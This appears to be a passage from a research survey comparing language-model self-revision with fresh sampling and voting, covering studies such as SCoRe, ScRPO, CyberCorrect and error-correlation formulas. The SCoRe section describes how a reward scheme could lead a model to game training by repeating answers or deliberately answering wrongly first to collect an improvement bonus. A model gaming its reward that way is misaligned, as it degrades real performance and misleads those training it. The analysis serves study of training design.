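A program test gives more precise feedback than a written comment, but a model can also fail to act on it. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) used 167 programming problems, each with a few public tests and many hidden ones. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, although the same public test kept failing. Retries also stopped as soon as a program passed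 the public tests, even if it would fail the hidden ones.

The researchers then also showed the models errors from the hidden tests. Revision caught up with independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but not for the 7-billion-parameter version. Overall, revising in response to the errors did no better than making independent attempts and using the same tests only to select the best program.

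The same doubt applies to long runs in which AI agents work on a theorem until a proof checker accepts their proof. An accepted proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much reflection contributed. A run can combine a stronger model, many parallel attempts, human guidance and a checker that rejects every failed proof. It can succeed without any agent repairing a faulty argument, because one fresh attempt happens to work. Successful runs also don't show how many other runs failed.

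To isolate the effect of reflection, researchers would have to test the same model with the same compute in two conditions. In one, agents would revise their proofs using the checker's error messages. In the other, they would start over after every failure, and the checker would only accept or reject each proof. The programming experiment comes close to this design, but it matched the number of solutions, not the compute.

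### Revision against fresh attempts

A fresh attempt removes the wrong answer from the context, which should help if seeing that answer makes the model repeat it. On AIME 2025, Gu and colleagues found that voting among independent answers beat chains of up to eight revisions. Within the chains, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find problems in its answer.

They tested three explanations for the gap:

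- **Voting:** taking a majority vote within each chain did not close it. Even a perfect selector left a gap, so the chains must have contained a right answer less often.
- **Longer input:** adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming problems at about 62–63%.
- **Less exploration:** solutions within a chain were more alike than independent ones, and models spent far fewer tokens thinking when they could see earlier solutions.

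The third explanation fits best. In Qwen3-14B, the researchers also found attention patterns typical of copying from earlier solutions, whether right or wrong, as expected if text already in the context stabilises an answer regardless of correctness. But they found these patterns in a few examples, and they did not disable the copying to see whether the model then explored more.

The models did less reasoning when revising, so an equal number of solutions didn't mean equal compute. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison at equal compute by counting the arithmetic operations in every call. Its model revises without randomness and is given only the question and its latest solution, so a solution it returns word for word is a strict fixed point, which further revision would not change.

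On MATH-500, 49% of first revisions were already fixed points, though the prompt did ask the model to reproduce any solution that needed no correction. At a fixed point, the method stops revising that solution and uses the remaining compute on a new one. A vote decides the final answer. The method reached 84.6% accuracy, the same as voting among independent samples alone, and 81.5% without the new solutions.

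Across models and tasks, which method did better depended largely on net repair, the number of answers corrected minus the number spoiled, as a share of all revisions. Ordinary voting did better by 8.7 percentage points on average when net repair was negative, while the mixed method did better by 1.3 points when it was above 0.25%. These results agree with the break-even rule.

Two variations did worse on MATH-500. When the model kept revising its answers by random sampling, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew. Adding a separate critique step made solutions reach a fixed point, where further revision no longer changed them, about three times as often, but it repaired fewer answers.

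Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared revision with voting at equal token budgets for five models on three tests, and revision scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.7% with six revision steps and 30.0% with six independent attempts.

The likely reason is the limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt. A hard competition problem can take more than that. When an attempt reaches the limit, a revision can continue from the unfinished work, while a new independent attempt has to start again. Gu and colleagues allowed their open-weight models 32,000 tokens, so a single attempt was much more likely to finish. Sharma and Chopra may therefore have measured the benefit of thinking for longer rather than the benefit of reconsidering a finished answer. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit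 would settle this. Each AIME test also has only 30 questions, so some of the smaller wins amount to a single question.

### Errors that fresh attempts share

Starting over gives the model a new context but the same weights. If a misconception makes one wrong answer likely, independent attempts will keep producing it. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates how much this weakens a vote with the formula

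N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent votes. Even an unlimited number would count as only 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among 65 attempts is right only about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy in this way on more than half of GPQA's hardest questions for two small models. Each fresh attempt lands in one of the basins, and voting selects the basin the model reaches most often, even if its answer is wrong.

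Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 points. But reasoning also cut the share of questions that the models usually got wrong by a factor of about 2.7, so majority voting remained about as useful overall.

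Whether it is better to think longer or start over depends partly on how correlated the errors are between separate attempts. In the model that *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes, separate attempts work better when this correlation is 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking works better when it is 0.5 or 0.8.

### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Training can change how a model responds to its own mistakes. The best-known early method is SCoRe, from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answers a question, is told that its solution may contain an error, and answers again.

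If training simply rewards both answers for being correct, the easiest strategy is to give the best possible first answer and then repeat it. That produces a very stable model that never corrects anything. SCoRe tries to prevent this with two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, plus a bonus for improvement:

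total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which re-implements SCoRe as a baseline, sets α to 10.

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

The bonus heavily rewards recovery and penalizes the loss of a right answer. With α = 10, the total reward equals 11r₂ − 9r₁, so if training credits the first answer with the whole total, the reward is highest when the model answers wrongly and then corrects itself. The penalty for departing from the original model limits this incentive, but a higher recovery rate after such training is convincing only if first answers have not become worse.

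Training may make revision a better use of compute than sampling. *PAG* (2025) reports that, after self-correction training, one round of correction on MATH-500 beat voting with four times the sampling budget, though the model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Voting also tends to gain little accuracy from extra samples after a point, so a large saving in compute can correspond to a small difference in accuracy.

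### Training on a model's own errors

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on their own mistakes, much as Fixed-Point Forcing did with Sudoku networks. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the researchers collected wrong solutions in an error pool. Every five training steps, the model received some of these solutions, wrote an analysis of each error and tried the problem again. If the new answer was right, the reward went only to the words of the analysis.

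The paper's main results are for single attempts, with no revision at test time. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 58.8% to 64.8% for the smaller model and from 74.6% to 77.8% for the larger one. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone reached 62.5% and 76.4%, so the full method added 2.3 and 1.4 points to the accuracy of first answers. Kang and colleagues' training on reflective transcripts also mostly improved first answers.

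Recovery from the error pool rose as well, from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0% for the smaller model and from 15.2% to 31.9% for the larger one. Some of that rise could come from the models getting better at mathematics in general. The pool contains no right answers, so these rates don't measure how often the trained models would change a right answer to a wrong one.

The low starting rates are more surprising than the rise. The pool included only errors on problems that the model had solved in four to seven of 12 fresh attempts, so another fresh attempt should succeed at least a third of the time. When shown its wrong solution, the model succeeded only 8% or 15% of the time. The required format for the analysis may have disrupted its usual reasoning, but the gap suggests that showing the model its wrong solution made the problem harder. A control that used the same format without the old solution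 would test this directly.

### How accurate self-checking has to be

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler system in which they could measure every checking error. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters to multiply integers and solve Sudoku. After generating each step, the same network labels it right or wrong and samples a new step if the label is "wrong".

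Let e₊ be the chance that the network accepts a wrong step and e₋ the chance that it rejects a right one. With unlimited retries, checking does not lower accuracy if and only if

e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

This matches the earlier condition that a model must reject wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Suppose each step is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 40% of wrong steps and rejects 30% of right ones. The odds that an accepted step is right rise from 4 to 4 × 0.7/0.4 = 7, which is a probability of 87.5%. Over ten steps, the chance of a fully correct solution rises from 11% to 26%, but it takes about 16 attempted steps instead of ten.

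The formula assumes that retries are independent. If a rejection indicates that the model doesn't understand the current position, the next attempt is also less likely to be right. Yu and colleagues derive a tighter limit on e₋ for that case.

In the experiments, learning to check made the smaller multiplication networks' first answers more accurate, even with checking switched off at test time. Using the checks raised accuracy further, as long as the network did not reject too many correct steps.

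Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on familiar problem sizes but did little for larger ones. In multiplication, it made the networks reject fewer right steps and accept more wrong ones, without making them better at telling the two apart. One reason they accepted more steps is that rejecting a right one wastes part of a limited budget. The effect resembles that of the verify-first prompt, which made GPT-4o-mini keep its right answers without correcting many wrong ones.

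### CyberCorrect: revision as a control system

Small changes to a loop can matter, as when adding "Wait" after a planted error made models notice it. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, built a much more elaborate loop around GPT-4, using ideas from control engineering. Its error detector combines three signals into a severity score from 0 to 1:

- disagreement among five fresh solutions (weight 0.40)
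- low stated confidence in any step (0.35)
- a step that doesn't follow from the one before (0.25)

If severity exceeds 0.3, the detector labels the error as arithmetic, a gap in logic or a false premise, and locates the faulty step. The model then receives an instruction suited to the error, such as redoing a particular calculation. The loop ends when severity changes by less than 0.05, when the answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, or after three rounds. If severity rises by more than 0.1, the program restores the previous version. The overshoot rate is the share of tasks with such a rise.

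The table gives results in percent on the paper's own set of 440 reasoning tasks, where GPT-4 scored 58.4% without correction. The share of right answers lost is calculated from the other published figures, assuming the first answers were equally accurate for each method. Chain-of-Verification is an earlier method that breaks an answer into smaller questions and checks each one.

| Method | Final accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Overshoot rate |
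|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reconsider" | 61.2 | 32.4 | about 18 | 22.7 |
| Self-Refine | 70.3 | 51.8 | about 17 | 18.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 73.6 | 58.3 | about 16 | 13.9 |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8 | 68.7 | about 12 | 8.2 |

Wu and colleagues report that CyberCorrect overshoots 41% less than Chain-of-Verification, and they treat overshoot as a measure of corrections that make an answer worse. But overshoot is a rise in CyberCorrect's own severity score, which the loop is designed to control. The share of right answers lost fell by only about a fifth. By the break-even rule, correction at CyberCorrect's rates would still lower the accuracy of a model that started above about 85%.

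Removing the system's detector lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, replacing the targeted instructions with generic ones lowered it by 5.6, removing the stopping rule by 3.1, and removing the rollback by 2.7. A simpler version that kept only the disagreement signal and allowed two rounds scored 77.9%, achieving about nine-tenths of the full system's gain over GPT-4 alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using fresh solutions to decide when to revise, then attempting a repair.

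Fresh solutions can also improve accuracy without any revision. A majority vote among five such solutions scored 67.5%, but CyberCorrect and its simpler version used more model calls per task, 14.7 and 7.3 respectively. The researchers did not test voting with that many calls, so part of the advantage may come from the extra sampling. The tasks also suited the detector, since 360 of the 440 contained a planted error of one of the three types it checks for. CyberCorrect beat Chain-of-Verification by 3.2 points on each of two public tests, MATH and StrategyQA, but the paper gives no voting results for either test.

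The detector also has the same weakness as a vote. If all five fresh solutions share a misconception and the model is confident in every step, severity stays low and the loop keeps the wrong answer.
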